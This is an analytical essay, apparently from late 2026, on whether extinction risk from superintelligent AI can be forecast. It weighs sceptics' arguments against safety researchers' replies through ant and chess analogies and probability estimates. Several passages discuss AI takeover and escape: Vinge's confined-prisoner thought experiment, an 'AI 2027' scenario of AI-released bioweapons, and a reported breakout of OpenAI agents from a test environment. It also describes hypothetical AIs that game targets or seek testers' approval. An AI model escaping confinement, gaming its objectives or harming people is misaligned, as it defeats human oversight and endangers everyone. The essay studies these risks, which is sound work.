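# Can the Danger of Superintelligent AI Be Forecast? The Sceptics' Case and the Safety Researchers' Replies

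## What is being forecast, and four ways it might be unknowable

Warnings that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause human extinction are about superintelligence, meaning an AI that far outperforms the best humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built one yet. Some of the people working towards it think it could kill everyone. Some of their critics argue that nobody can know what it would do, without claiming that it would be safe. The dispute is decades old and reached a mass audience in September 2026.

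On September 8, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, and that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. The Next Web's article *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* cautioned that Hubinger's figure was a personal estimate, not a company forecast, and that subjective probabilities of unprecedented events are not measurements.

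Hubinger thought the risk from current models was low. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81*, he feared recursive self-improvement, in which companies hand AI development over to AI systems and progress becomes too fast for humans to oversee. Coxon's post passed 170 million views. Within days, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed with him, and President Trump called the idea of an AI takeover a hoax.

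These arguments were not new. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, counted at least four earlier resignations or mass statements since 2023, several from more senior people; a similar post by Jan Leike on leaving OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million views. He attributed the difference in attention to timing, especially public anger about data centres, and perhaps to a cascade in which people adopt a belief because they see others holding it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence for or against the warning.

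Some critics complained that AI companies were hyping their products to raise their valuations and attract regulation that would suit them. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) contrasts this charge with months of conversations with employees who sounded increasingly frightened. Philip Ball, in Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, objected more to the framing than to the numbers. He argued that talk of extinction lets the industry set the terms of the debate and draws attention away from harms already under way. Both complaints could be entirely fair and the warning could still be true. A different complaint is that the danger cannot be known in advance, and to assess it we first have to say what is being forecast.

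### Superintelligence, and how near it is

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British mathematician I. J. Good (1965) described a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He reasoned that such a machine could design better machines, since designing machines is one of those activities. This was an early outline of the fear of recursive self-improvement.

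Current definitions of superintelligence differ. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, a petition from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute with more than 71,000 signatures, concerns AI that can significantly outperform all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks. The institute wrote "most" instead when announcing it. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of Sanders and Casar's bill in the US Congress, sets a much lower bar, requiring only that a system match human performance across a broad range of tasks. A system that did the work of an ordinary office professional might meet that test and be nothing like Good's machine. A prediction that superintelligence will arrive by 2030 could therefore be correct under the bill's definition but wrong under the petition's.

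The psychologist Steven Pinker doubts that the word "superintelligent" has a definite meaning. He argues that any intelligent system is a mechanism good at some problems and not others, and that observation and experiment limit what it can know. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, the blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander replied that a cruise ship is bigger than a person even though "bigger" has awkward borderline cases, and that AI models good at one kind of task tend to be good at others. Alexander has the stronger argument about the definition, since a system that beat people at essentially every task would count as superintelligent whether or not intelligence is a single quantity. But Pinker's point about experiment still holds, because however well a system reasons, it would have to discover some facts by observation or experiment.

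As of December 2026, no AI meets the strict definition. The same letter acknowledges that AI still trails humans at some things while beating them at many others. An internal OpenAI model has solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. Singal's *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony* observed in November that many programmers now supervise AI agents that write the code. That same month, OpenAI said it would hold back its latest model over safety concerns. Anthropic's August assessment, quoted in International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds*, rated the risk of catastrophe from automated AI research as low, but with less confidence than before and with "early signs of potential acceleration". From this evidence, some well-informed people could expect superintelligence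 in a year or two, and others not for decades.

### What "doom" covers

Misalignment means that an AI pursues aims its developers or users did not intend. The AI need not be malicious or conscious. Suppose a hospital asks an AI to cut waiting times, and it meets the target by quietly turning away the patients who take longest to treat, which nobody wanted. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, which made the idea less abstract.

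Extinction risk is the chance that every human dies. It excludes both a collapse of civilisation with survivors and a future in which people live under machines they cannot control. P(doom) is slang for a person's stated probability of an AI catastrophe, but people use it for different catastrophes over different periods. Samuel Marks of Anthropic, backing Coxon, wrote of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)" without specifying the other outcomes. Surveys of AI researchers have also grouped extinction with permanent disempowerment.

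Several figures were circulating by the autumn of 2026. Geoffrey Hinton won a Nobel prize for work on neural networks. CBS News interviewed Max Tegmark, a physicist and AI researcher at MIT, in *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*. *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026) collected Alexander's estimates, and *AI could possibly end humanity* (Broad and Metz) cited the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord on pandemics for comparison.

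| Speaker | Figure | Outcome | Time span | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | more than 10% | AI kills all humans | next decade | The Next Web |
| Hinton | 10% to 20% | AI-driven catastrophe | none given | Lichtenberg |
| Tegmark | well above 50% | humans lose control, if an unrestrained race goes on | next few decades | CBS News |
| Alexander | one in five to one in three | AI kills all humans | none given | Pinker |
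| Ord | one in 30 | existential catastrophe from a pandemic | 100 years | Broad and Metz |

Tegmark may not be the most frightened of the five, although his entry in the second column makes him look it. If we take his figure as 50% and suppose that one loss of control in ten kills everyone, the chance of extinction by that route is 5% over a few decades, which is below Hubinger's figure for a single decade. Tegmark's estimate is also conditional on nobody restraining the race, and he campaigns for restraint.

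Time spans mislead just as easily. If the risk were exactly 10% in every decade, the chance of extinction within thirty years would be 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, which sits comfortably inside Alexander's undated range. He and Hubinger might not disagree at all. Ord's one in 30, spread evenly over a century, comes to roughly a third of 1% per decade, so Hubinger's figure is about thirty times as high and not three times, as a glance might suggest. Even that comparison is loose, because Ord's "existential catastrophe" includes disasters that leave survivors with no prospect of recovery. (The even spread is only for the arithmetic. Someone who fears recursive self-improvement would expect most of the danger to fall in a short period.)

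### The bare argument

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, replied to Coxon in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026). Coxon had not set out his reasoning step by step, so Marcus had to guess at it. With the gaps filled in, the case that Coxon and Hubinger hinted at runs roughly as follows.

1. AI companies will build a superintelligence, probably by having AI systems improve their successors.
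2. It will be misaligned, because nobody knows how to give it the aims its developers intend.
3. In pursuing its aims it will act in ways that leave no humans alive, either by removing them as obstacles or by taking what they need to live.
4. Humans will be unable to stop it.

If all four premises hold, everyone dies. Hardly anyone who takes the argument seriously is certain of all four. Someone who puts the chance of everyone dying at 15% thinks at least one premise is probably false.

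A probability of extinction would have to come from the chance that all four premises are true, which is the chance of the first, times the chance of the second given the first, times the chance of the third given those two, and so on. Four steps at 60% each give about 13%. But it is easy to forget that each chance assumes the earlier premises are true. Companies that rush to superintelligence have probably also skimped on alignment and safeguards, so the later premises become more likely once the early ones hold. If the last two steps are raised to 80%, the answer is 23%. *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction* (Davila Montenegro, 2026) makes this point against simply multiplying guesses. It adds that a date is a further claim, because even if AI has dangerous capabilities by 2030, extinction by then would also require those capabilities to be deployed, every safeguard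 to fail and all humans to die by the same date.

Critics dispute different steps of the argument. Marcus grants that superintelligence will presumably come eventually, but he does not believe that machines are trying to take over the world, or will be soon. His main objection is that, even given a superintelligence with a motive, somebody still has to explain how this would lead to the death of every last person. That is a fair demand of an argument about extinction, but it would have much less force against a claim that AI might kill a hundred million people, or take power and keep everyone alive.

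### Actions, goals, arrival, probability

Marcus mostly objects to what the warnings assert. Calling the danger unknowable is a different kind of objection, and people who make it may mean any of four things.

Sceptics may mean that nobody can forecast the particular actions of a superintelligence. The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge gave this doubt its best-known form in a 1993 essay on the coming "singularity". In one ending of "AI 2027", a scenario that Alexander and others published in April 2025, an AI releases a dozen quietly spreading biological weapons in mid-2030, lets them infect almost everyone, and triggers them with a chemical spray. Nobody could know that a superintelligence would choose that method over the thousands of others open to it, including ones no human has thought of. How much this weakens the argument depends on whether premise 4 requires a known method or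 only that some method would work.

Or they may mean its goals. Suppose a company trains an AI to do medical research, and it behaves well in every test. It might be pursuing cures, or it might be pursuing high marks from its testers, which it has so far earned by finding cures. The company could not tell which from the tests alone, and the difference could appear only once the system was powerful enough to get the marks some other way. A critic can add that if nobody can tell what a superintelligence would aim at, nobody can tell that its aims would be deadly. Defenders of premises 2 and 3 have to answer this doubt.

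Whether and when superintelligence arrives is a separate unknown, and the first premise depends on it. Coxon told the Wall Street Journal that things "could be out of control already" by the end of 2027, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in November, in *AI #195*, that superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year if trends continued, and also might not. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told CBS News that present systems are nowhere near the general capabilities of humans, and Darrell West of the Brookings Institution expected a comprehensive match to take years, if not decades. Unlike the sceptics who say that nobody can know, Mitchell and West are making forecasts, which need evidence as much as a forecast that superintelligence will arrive next year.

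A single forecaster can be vague about timing too. "AI 2027" called 2027 the most likely year, but its median estimates were somewhat later. These estimates are consistent because, when a few early years seem relatively likely and a long tail of later years can't be ruled out, the most likely single year comes well before the median, the year by which the event has an even chance of having happened.

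Last, a critic may mean the probability of catastrophe itself. *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus*, in Talking Points Memo, complained that AI researchers were putting numbers on things for which they had no "ability or framework to assign probabilities". Hubinger's figure of "more than 10%" covers both 11% and 60%, and there are no past superintelligences to check either against, whereas an insurer pricing a house fire has records of many houses. Someone can hold this view and still find every premise of the argument plausible, and the same article did not dismiss the warnings. Some who raise the objection would not like that it also applies to low estimates. The Next Web noted that some researchers put the risk at effectively zero, and if no framework exists for assigning a probability, they have no basis for that figure either.

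## The ant comparison

Sceptics who doubt that we can predict what a superintelligence would do or want often compare us to insects trying to forecast people. In *My thoughts on AI safety*, the economist and blogger Noah Smith (2025) wrote that the question of what a godlike AI would do seems at first "utterly unknowable". He compared it to ants asking, five million years ago, what humans, who did not yet exist, might do to their anthills in 2025. He accepted that such an AI might kill everyone, and knew of no law of the universe that ruled it out. But he thought one could tell a story of unforeseen catastrophe about many technologies, including video games so absorbing that nobody has children, and that a species afraid of every such story would never have taken up farming.

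Smith's ants are not clever enough to think about the question, and they are also asking about a creature that nobody has seen, five million years ahead. Even a brilliant human living among the apes of that time would not have foreseen the suburban lawn. So some of the comparison's force comes from the length of time rather than the gap in intelligence, but the people now arguing about superintelligence mostly have years or decades in mind.

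### Vinge's opaque wall

*Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), an essay on the singularity presented at a NASA symposium, contains an earlier version of the comparison. Vinge expected machines of greater-than-human intelligence to bring a world as different from the human past "as we humans are from the lower animals". He thought science-fiction writers had been the first to feel the difficulty of seeing past that change, because they try to write specific stories about what technology may do. They could once set their fantasies millions of years ahead, but now they met "an opaque wall across the future" that was close. Vinge had "only analogies to point to" for what would happen a month or two after the singularity.

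He made plenty of forecasts all the same. He would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Automation would take over higher and higher-level jobs until mass technological unemployment finally came. The runaway would be faster than any earlier technical revolution, and would probably surprise even the researchers who set it off. Governments could not prevent it, however frightened they were, because every advance in automation gives an advantage to whoever makes it. He even named a sign that would count against him, which was hardware progress levelling off in the early 2000s. (Processor clock speeds did stall at about that time, but total computing power went on growing.)

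The forecast about jobs has not come true so far. In a 2026 post on his blog, Noahpinion, Smith observed that AI had not significantly disrupted employment. The period forecast for the arrival of superhuman intelligence ends in four years.

These forecasts about markets, rival governments and surprised researchers do not contradict the opaque wall, because they concern events before it. But Vinge also made a forecast about what lies beyond it. The engineer Eric Drexler had argued that people could confine superhuman machines and use their results safely. In reply, Vinge asked his readers to imagine being locked in their own homes by masters who thought a million times more slowly. The prisoner could spend ten years planning an escape while just over five minutes passed for the masters, and Vinge had little doubt that the prisoner would find a way out. He did not say how, and he assumed that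 the prisoner would want to leave. That assumption is a claim about goals and needs a separate defence.

### The anthill on the building site

People who fear superintelligence also use an ant comparison. The American Conservative's *Will AI Kill Us All?* gives the usual version, in which a construction crew that doesn't hate ants kicks over an anthill because it is where they want to build a skyscraper.

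Smith compares forecasters to ants to argue that they cannot know what a superintelligence would do. In the building-site comparison the ants are casualties, which illustrates a prediction that a powerful agent busy with its own projects will destroy weaker creatures in its way. The prediction covers what happens to the anthill, though not whether the crew is building a skyscraper or a car park. Someone who believes that nobody can know anything about a superintelligence has to reject this prediction, along with every reassuring one.

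We can also check the prediction against what has happened to ants. *The abundance, biomass, and distribution of ants on Earth* (Schultheiss, Nooten and colleagues, 2022) estimates that there are about 20 quadrillion ants, or about 2.5 million for every living person. Builders have destroyed a great many anthills, yet ants remain abundant. The United States even spent decades trying to eradicate imported fire ants from the South, and they are still there. Taken at face value, then, the comparison suggests that a superintelligence would kill the people who happened to be in its way, which would be horrific, but that most of humanity would survive.

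A defender of the comparison could answer that ants are unusually hard to wipe out, because they are small, breed fast and live almost anywhere. The Xerces blue, a butterfly of San Francisco's coastal dunes, died out in the early 1940s after the city built over them, though nobody meant it any harm. People need farmland, fresh water and a fairly narrow range of temperatures, so we might have more in common with the butterfly. The danger to us would then depend on how much of the Earth an AI used. An AI that was content with a few thousand data centres would leave most people alone, but one that wanted all the energy and matter it could get would not. The ant comparison doesn't show which to expect. That depends on whether capable agents with very different goals would all seek ever more resources, as the claim known as instrumental convergence holds.

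Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales, thinks such stories confuse intelligence with power. In *How would AI kill all humans?*, a September 2026 commentary for CNA, he considered the philosopher Nick Bostrom's example of an AI that turns all available matter into paperclips. Walsh pointed out that its factories would need planning permission, interest groups would go to court, and environmental activists would block the bulldozers, much as people already resist data centres. Ants can do none of this, which counts against comparing humans to them. Walsh's argument is a good reason to doubt that a somewhat superhuman AI could do as it liked. It is weaker if the AI could build without permission or persuade the planners, and sceptics and safety researchers would disagree about how soon that might be.

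### The catch-22

In the same commentary, Walsh complained about an "annoying catch-22 paradox". If you ask how a superintelligence would kill everyone, people who fear it may tell you that only a superintelligence could say. He compared this to asking the family dog to imagine thermonuclear war.

The alarmed side does argue like this. The American Conservative argues openly that we "don't need to know all the specific details now" because we are not the superintelligence doing the planning. By September 2026 Smith was himself calling for more public concern about AI, but in Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* he remarked that AI researchers tend not to think very hard about how AI would kill us. He wrote that they take it for granted that anything smart enough could do it, and that a mind with "alien and inscrutable" motives might well choose to. He had said almost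 the same thing about superintelligence the previous December, to explain why he had so little to add.

Walsh's dog helps the people he is complaining about more than Smith's ants would. A dog that cannot imagine thermonuclear war can still die in one, so our failure to think of a method does not make us safe. But the dog cannot imagine a rabies vaccine either. Its ignorance covers the good things its owners might do as well as the bad. The appeal to unknowability is therefore a fair answer to someone who says "you can't name a method, so there isn't one", and it is no reason at all to expect a catastrophe. (It is closely related to Vinge's principle, that anyone who could predict every action of a smarter agent would be as capable as that agent.)

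Walsh listed five ways in which AI might kill everyone, roughly from the vaguest to the most precise, and argued that this was also the order from least to most probable. He therefore ranked the first, an unimaginable method, as the least likely. But "AI kills everyone somehow" covers every particular method, so it cannot be less likely than any one of them. Walsh may have meant only the methods that no human has thought of. In that case his ranking assumes that people have already thought of most of the likely ones, just as a dog would probably assume that its own list of dangers to dogs covered most of the likely ones.

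Smith was not the first to imagine a forecaster in prehistory. Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast Doom Debates, did so in a 2023 debate with Quintin Pope, a researcher who argued from the behaviour of existing systems that the alignment problem was basically solved. In *AI Alignment Is Solved?!*, Shapira said this was like surveying the Earth a million years ago, seeing fish that swim and beavers that build dams, and refusing to believe that some species would one day go to the moon. Smith's ants are wrong if they think they can know the future, while Shapira's surveyor is wrong to trust the evidence in front of him. Both comparisons make the future look strange, and Shapira's is a fair warning against assuming that a more capable AI will behave like today's. But a surveyor who could not foresee the moon landing could not have foreseen wars or hospitals either, so Shapira, who puts the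 chance of doom at about 50%, needs some further reason to expect doom in particular.

### How far people differ from ants

Unlike ants, which had no part in making humans, people choose what an AI learns from, test it, study its internal workings and watch how it behaves when something goes wrong. They can also study its weaker predecessors. Vinge thought this mattered. "We are the initiators," he wrote, free to set the starting conditions, although he added that, as with an avalanche, it may not be clear which nudge is the right one.

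According to *The simple case for AI catastrophe in four steps* (2026), developers cannot specify what AI minds will want or verify what they will do, and can only "grow and shape them". That makes a developer more like a dog breeder than a watchmaker. This limits what developers can know, but breeders know a good deal about dogs, and certainly more than ants knew about us.

The other reply is that AI systems might build the superintelligence instead of people. Smith argued on Noahpinion in November 2026 that if AI systems take over AI research and progress becomes explosive, human work on alignment will immediately fall behind, and the AI will decide on its own alignment. People would have built the superintelligence's ancestor, and how much they could learn from studying it would depend on how many generations separated the two and whether each generation passed its aims on to the next.

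Every version of the comparison also places ants, people and superintelligence on a single scale of intelligence. Pinker objects to extrapolating from animals to dull humans, to smart humans and on to AI. Alexander replied that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point the series will pass human intelligence. That is enough for his own argument, which requires only that AI surpass us, but the ant comparison also requires the gap to be enormous. A superintelligence might be as far above us as we are above ants, or only as far as Einstein was above an average physics student, who could have followed quite a lot of his work.

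The physicist David Deutsch denies that the larger distance is possible. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) he argued that human beings are "universal explainers", able in principle to understand anything that any mind can understand. He based this on an analogy with computers. Any general-purpose computer can run every program that any other can, given enough time and memory, so beyond a certain threshold computers differ only in speed and memory. Deutsch thinks minds have a similar threshold, which people have crossed and ants and dogs have not. A superintelligence might think faster than we do and remember more, but we can add speed and memory to our own thinking with machines, or with pen and paper. If he is right, the ant comparison fails, because we could understand any explanation a superintelligence could, whereas ants cannot understand explanations at all.

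The step from computers to minds is doubtful. Given enough centuries, a clerk could carry out by hand every calculation that a large AI model performs and still understand nothing about what the model was doing. Deutsch can answer that understanding is a kind of computation, so a mind that can run any program can run that one too, but this doesn't establish how long the clerk would need to run it.

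Vinge called a human-like mind that only runs faster "weak superhumanity" and a mind of a different kind "strong superhumanity". He imagined a dog's mind running at very high speed and asked whether a thousand years of a dog's life would add up to any human insight. Deutsch can agree about the dog and say that people have already crossed the line between the two kinds of mind, so any superhumanity would be weak. However, the prisoner who escaped while five minutes passed for the masters needed only weak superhumanity. The masters could perhaps have understood the escape plan, given a few years to read it.

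Speed, memory and scale could therefore matter a great deal even if Deutsch is right. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Smith quotes on Noahpinion, estimates that today's AIs work at about ten times human speed and that an automated researcher, which needs no nights or weekends off, would do roughly 50 times as much work in a week as a human. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), an introduction to extinction risk from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, adds that when people automate a computational task, machines usually end up doing it far better and faster, and on a far greater scale. It says that in the board game Go, AI went within a year from never having won a match against even the worst human professionals to never losing one against the best.

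The Navier–Stokes problem is a more recent example. Mathematicians had worked on it for most of a century, and Patel says the AI solved it in 88 hours. Deutsch would expect people to be able to understand the solution. But that ability did not help anyone find it first, and in a conflict, a side that understands its opponent's move only after it has been made may already have lost.

Part of Deutsch's philosophy also supports Smith. Deutsch follows Karl Popper in holding that nobody can predict the content of future knowledge, because anyone who could say what a discovery will be would already have made it. If a superintelligence got its way through new discoveries, we could not say in advance what they would be, even if we could understand them afterwards. So although Deutsch rejects the idea that we are like ants, his view implies that we could not forecast much of what a superintelligence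 did.

### Smith's own forecasts

Smith soon gave up his agnosticism. In the same December essay, he promised to explain why he was "not very afraid" that superintelligence would destroy humanity. He restated the reason two months later in Noahpinion's *Updated thoughts on AI risk*. He expected that an AI advanced enough to control the physical world would already have understood that peaceful coexistence is a better long-term bet than genocide. Smarter people and richer societies tend to be more peaceful, and he "sort of" expected the same of smarter AI.

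This is a forecast of what a superintelligence would want, and it is in tension with Smith's statement in December that "We can't really know what it would want to do". It also relies on one pattern in human history. In the same post Smith compared an AI takeover to what European settlers did to Native American civilisation, and the settlers had the richer society. If human history is good evidence about superintelligence, that episode counts too. If it isn't, the reassurance fails and the ant comparison remains unanswered.

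A few days before that post, Smith (2026), in *You are no longer the smartest type of thing on Earth*, wrote that people would from now on be "sleeping next to a tiger". His pet rabbit had accidentally bitten his finger, and he reflected that a tiger would have killed him. A tiger's owner may not know when or why it will bite, but knows what its teeth can do, and so knows much more about the danger than Smith's ants did. When readers asked why he had become so gloomy, Smith said that the rabbit had been ill and he had been in a bad mood.

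He had a more serious reason too. AI agents could now write and run software for long stretches without supervision, and he worried that people would misuse them to cause mass death, most likely through biology. He put numbers on this in March 2026, in an interview with Shapira, in *This Top Economist's P(Doom) Just Shot Up 10x!*

| Source of the danger | Outcome | Earlier estimate | March 2026 |
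|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term superintelligence | extinction | 0.1% | "pretty much" the same |
| Long-term superintelligence | collapse of civilisation | perhaps 1% | "pretty much" the same |
| Powerful agents that obey people | collapse or extinction | no separate figure | roughly 10% |

Smith's old figure of 0.1% is for the death of everyone, while his new figure of 10% includes disasters with survivors, so the difference doesn't mean that he became a hundred times more worried about extinction. When Shapira suggested that half of the 10% might be a collapse from which humanity never recovered, Smith said he did not have a good enough grasp of the question to give a useful number. The "10x" in the title roughly fits his estimate for collapse, which rose from about 1% to about 10%, but that rise has little to do with superintelligence.

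Smith's 0.1% is a strange figure for someone who finds the question unknowable, because it means being 99.9% sure that a superintelligence would not kill everyone. Most people on either side of the dispute would claim less certainty. Smith chose the figure because he thought a superintelligence would have so little reason to kill us, though he warned that people are bad at estimating small probabilities. He reached the 10% partly by asking several AI models, whose estimates began at 1.5% and rose as he "badgered" them with further considerations. That rise is not good evidence, because he pressed the models from only one side and might have lowered their estimates again by arguing the opposite case. He also drew on a 2023 study of forecasters, whose answers he remembered as clustering near zero and near 10%.

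He explained the change with a sequence from chatbot to genie to god. He had expected that by the time an AI was powerful enough to be dangerous, it would be following its own aims. Instead, agents were becoming much more capable while still doing what people told them, and he decided that "a genie is more dangerous than a god" because some people will make terrible wishes. For the same reason, he finds it mildly reassuring when an agent goes rogue. His view depends on there being a few people who would like to kill everyone, which is not hard to believe, and on whether an AI could give them the means, so it doesn't require knowing anything about an alien mind.

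That last question is one for biologists, and many of them doubt that even a superintelligent AI could do it without much better data. In *Two missing pieces*, Smith urged readers not to listen to them, arguing that experts "mistake human difficulties for universal difficulty". By December 4, in *AI biosecurity* (Smith and Naam, 2026), a discussion with the technology writer Ramez Naam, he was calling this the most pressing issue facing the species. He could be right about the experts, since mathematicians did underestimate what AI would do in their field. But he is now arguing that what people find hard is little guide to what a far more capable AI would find hard. This is the ant comparison again, used this time as a reason for alarm.

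## The chess comparison: predicting the result without the moves

The ant comparison suggests that a superintelligence would be unpredictable but does not prove it. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has offered a proof that we can't fully predict the actions of a mind smarter than ours. Decades earlier, Karl Popper offered a proof that we can't fully predict the growth of knowledge. Safety researchers can accept much of both proofs, but they reply that someone who can't guess a chess champion's moves can still predict who will win.

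### Yampolskiy's proof

In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) argued by contradiction that nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict the particular actions of a smarter-than-human system, even if they know its final goals.

1. Suppose that a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.
2. That person could then make the same decisions.
3. So that person would be as smart as the superintelligence.
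4. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so the supposition is false.

This is essentially Vinge's principle set out as a proof. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* illustrates it with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who knew exactly where Deep Blue would move could play at least as well by making those moves. Arbital limits the principle to domains too complicated for perfect play. That excludes noughts and crosses, where a child who has learned the game can draw with any opponent, however intelligent.

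A reader of the Arbital article objected that a person could predict Deep Blue's moves exactly by working through its program with pencil and paper. The calculation would take far too long to help during a game, so the principle needs a time limit. With that limit, the principle seems right about chess.

Yampolskiy's proof supports a narrower claim than his title. If nobody can predict all of a superintelligence's decisions, it follows only that we will fail to predict some of them. A chess beginner can often predict that Kasparov will recapture a queen without being able to play at his level. Yampolskiy concedes that better-than-random prediction remains possible, and that we can often foresee what a system will achieve without knowing the steps. He also quotes people who disagreed with Vinge about the opaque wall. Bostrom expected a superintelligence to spread through space in a sphere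 growing at a good fraction of the speed of light, and the physicist Michael Nielsen thought the laws of physics would at least let us rule out some futures.

Yampolskiy, who is himself alarmed about superintelligence, concludes that unpredictability makes "100% safe AI" impossible. That doesn't follow from the proof. Deep Blue's programmers couldn't predict its moves, but they could be confident that it would never move a bishop like a knight. Guaranteeing that a system is safe means showing that nothing it might do is harmful. That may well be impossible for a superintelligence, but it is a different task from predicting what the system will do.

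### Popper's argument and the charge of prophecy

Popper was attacking the claim, made by Marxists and others, that they had found the laws of history. Naimisha Forest's *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes the argument from his 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*.

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
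3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.

He concluded that no scientific theory of historical development can serve as a basis for prediction, and that it is a mistake to search for one. He found the second premise convincing in itself, since "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow", but admitted that this was not a formal proof. He said he had one elsewhere, showing that no scientific predictor, whether a person or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results.

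Popper wrote that his argument ruled out social predictions only to the extent that new knowledge might affect the events predicted. Economists, for example, could still test a theory by predicting what would happen under certain conditions. But a superintelligence would presumably produce a great deal of new knowledge, so sceptics have some reason to think the argument applies to it.

Deutsch calls a forecast that ignores this limit "prophecy". He told the podcaster Joseph Walker, in *Against Bayesianism*, that nobody forecasting energy supplies in 1900 could have included nuclear power, because scientists had only just discovered radioactivity. Even someone who knew by magic that nuclear power was coming would have gone wrong, he said. They could not have foreseen an environmental movement that opposed it, so they might have predicted that it would replace fossil fuels and prevent global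 warming.

*Why I no longer find rationalist AI safety arguments*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses this reasoning against "AI 2027". Its author calls any attempt to specify the path of scientific advance a form of prophecy, however mathematical it looks. He or she also predicts that AI will not cause long-term unemployment and that the future will probably be richer, healthier and safer. Those forecasts depend on future discoveries too, so if the argument defeats "AI 2027", it also defeats them.

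Deutsch is more careful and allows a prediction if it rests on a good explanation, meaning one whose rivals have failed under criticism. He praised a book from around 1970, *Will the Soviet Union Survive Until 1984?*, for explaining why the Soviet system could not last. Its author could not have known what anyone would discover or decide over the next twenty years, yet his date was only seven years early (Deutsch said five). Deutsch also made a prediction about artificial minds in *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, a conversation with Pinker and Walker. He said that if people forced a truly general AI to work for them, the only possible outcome he could see was a slave revolt.

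That is a forecast of how a mind that creates new knowledge would behave, and he makes it because he thinks he understands why it would happen. By his own standard, then, a warning about superintelligence isn't prophecy merely because the superintelligence would make discoveries. Critics have to show what is wrong with the explanation behind the warning.

### Kasparov and the drive to the airport

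Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave the best-known version of the chess reply in his October 2008 essay *Belief in Intelligence*. He asked what it means to believe that Kasparov is a better player than "Mr. G", a lesser grandmaster. Yudkowsky was too weak a player to tell them apart by their moves, so in any position he would guess that either man would play the best move Yudkowsky himself could find. His belief changed only his forecast of the result, where he put more probability on final positions in which Kasparov had won.

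He also gave an everyday example. A friend is driving you to the airport through a city you don't know. You can't predict which way your friend will go at each junction, but you are confident that you will arrive. You would be just as confident if you started from another part of the city. Your confidence depends on believing that your friend wants you to catch the flight, knows the roads and plans well enough to get you there.

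In *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, on the If Anyone Builds It site, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the institute's president, say they could not predict the moves of Stockfish 17, a chess program far better than any human, but could easily predict that it would beat them. They expect the same of AIs acting in the world. The smarter such an AI is, the harder it is to predict exactly what it will do, and the easier it is to predict that it will achieve its goal. This combination is known as Vingean uncertainty.

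### RandomBlue

The moves of a chess game determine its result, so being sure of the result but unsure of the moves can seem contradictory.

Suppose that before each of Deep Blue's turns you write down a probability for every legal move. A second machine, RandomBlue, plays by drawing its moves at random from your list. If you gave Deep Blue a 30% chance of pushing a certain pawn, RandomBlue pushes that pawn 30% of the time. Before any single move, you have the same expectations about what each machine will play. But against a good player you would bet on Deep Blue and not on RandomBlue.

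The difference comes from moves that lose the game for reasons too deep for you to notice. Suppose you give these moves a total probability of 5% in each position. Deep Blue detects and avoids most of them. RandomBlue plays one about once in every twenty moves, so the chance that it plays at least one in forty moves is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%.

You would also draw different conclusions from a surprising move. If Deep Blue makes it, you conclude that it is probably better than it looked, but if RandomBlue makes it, you conclude that the program happened to draw a bad move. Yudkowsky and Soares explain that the rules of chess determine which moves win, but nobody can work out all the consequences of those rules. Your probabilities for single moves don't include your belief that Deep Blue can work out more of these consequences than you can.

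The chess comparison doesn't conflict with Yampolskiy's proof, which was only about actions, but it is a less complete answer to Popper. In chess, nearly all the discoveries you fail to foresee will help the stronger player, so your ignorance of them doesn't make the result harder to predict. In history, discoveries help all sides. Deutsch told Walker that a small number of people might work on ways to destroy civilisation, but a large number could work on countermeasures. Applying the chess comparison to superintelligence requires assuming that the machine would make most of the discoveries that mattered, and make them sooner than its opponents. That is plausible if the machine is far ahead of everyone else, but much less so if many AIs of similar ability are working for different people.

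A follower of Deutsch could add that a chess engine doesn't create knowledge in his sense, because it searches among moves the rules already allow. A discovery in biology or engineering can create options nobody had listed, and some of those might help the weaker side.

### How sure a rating makes you

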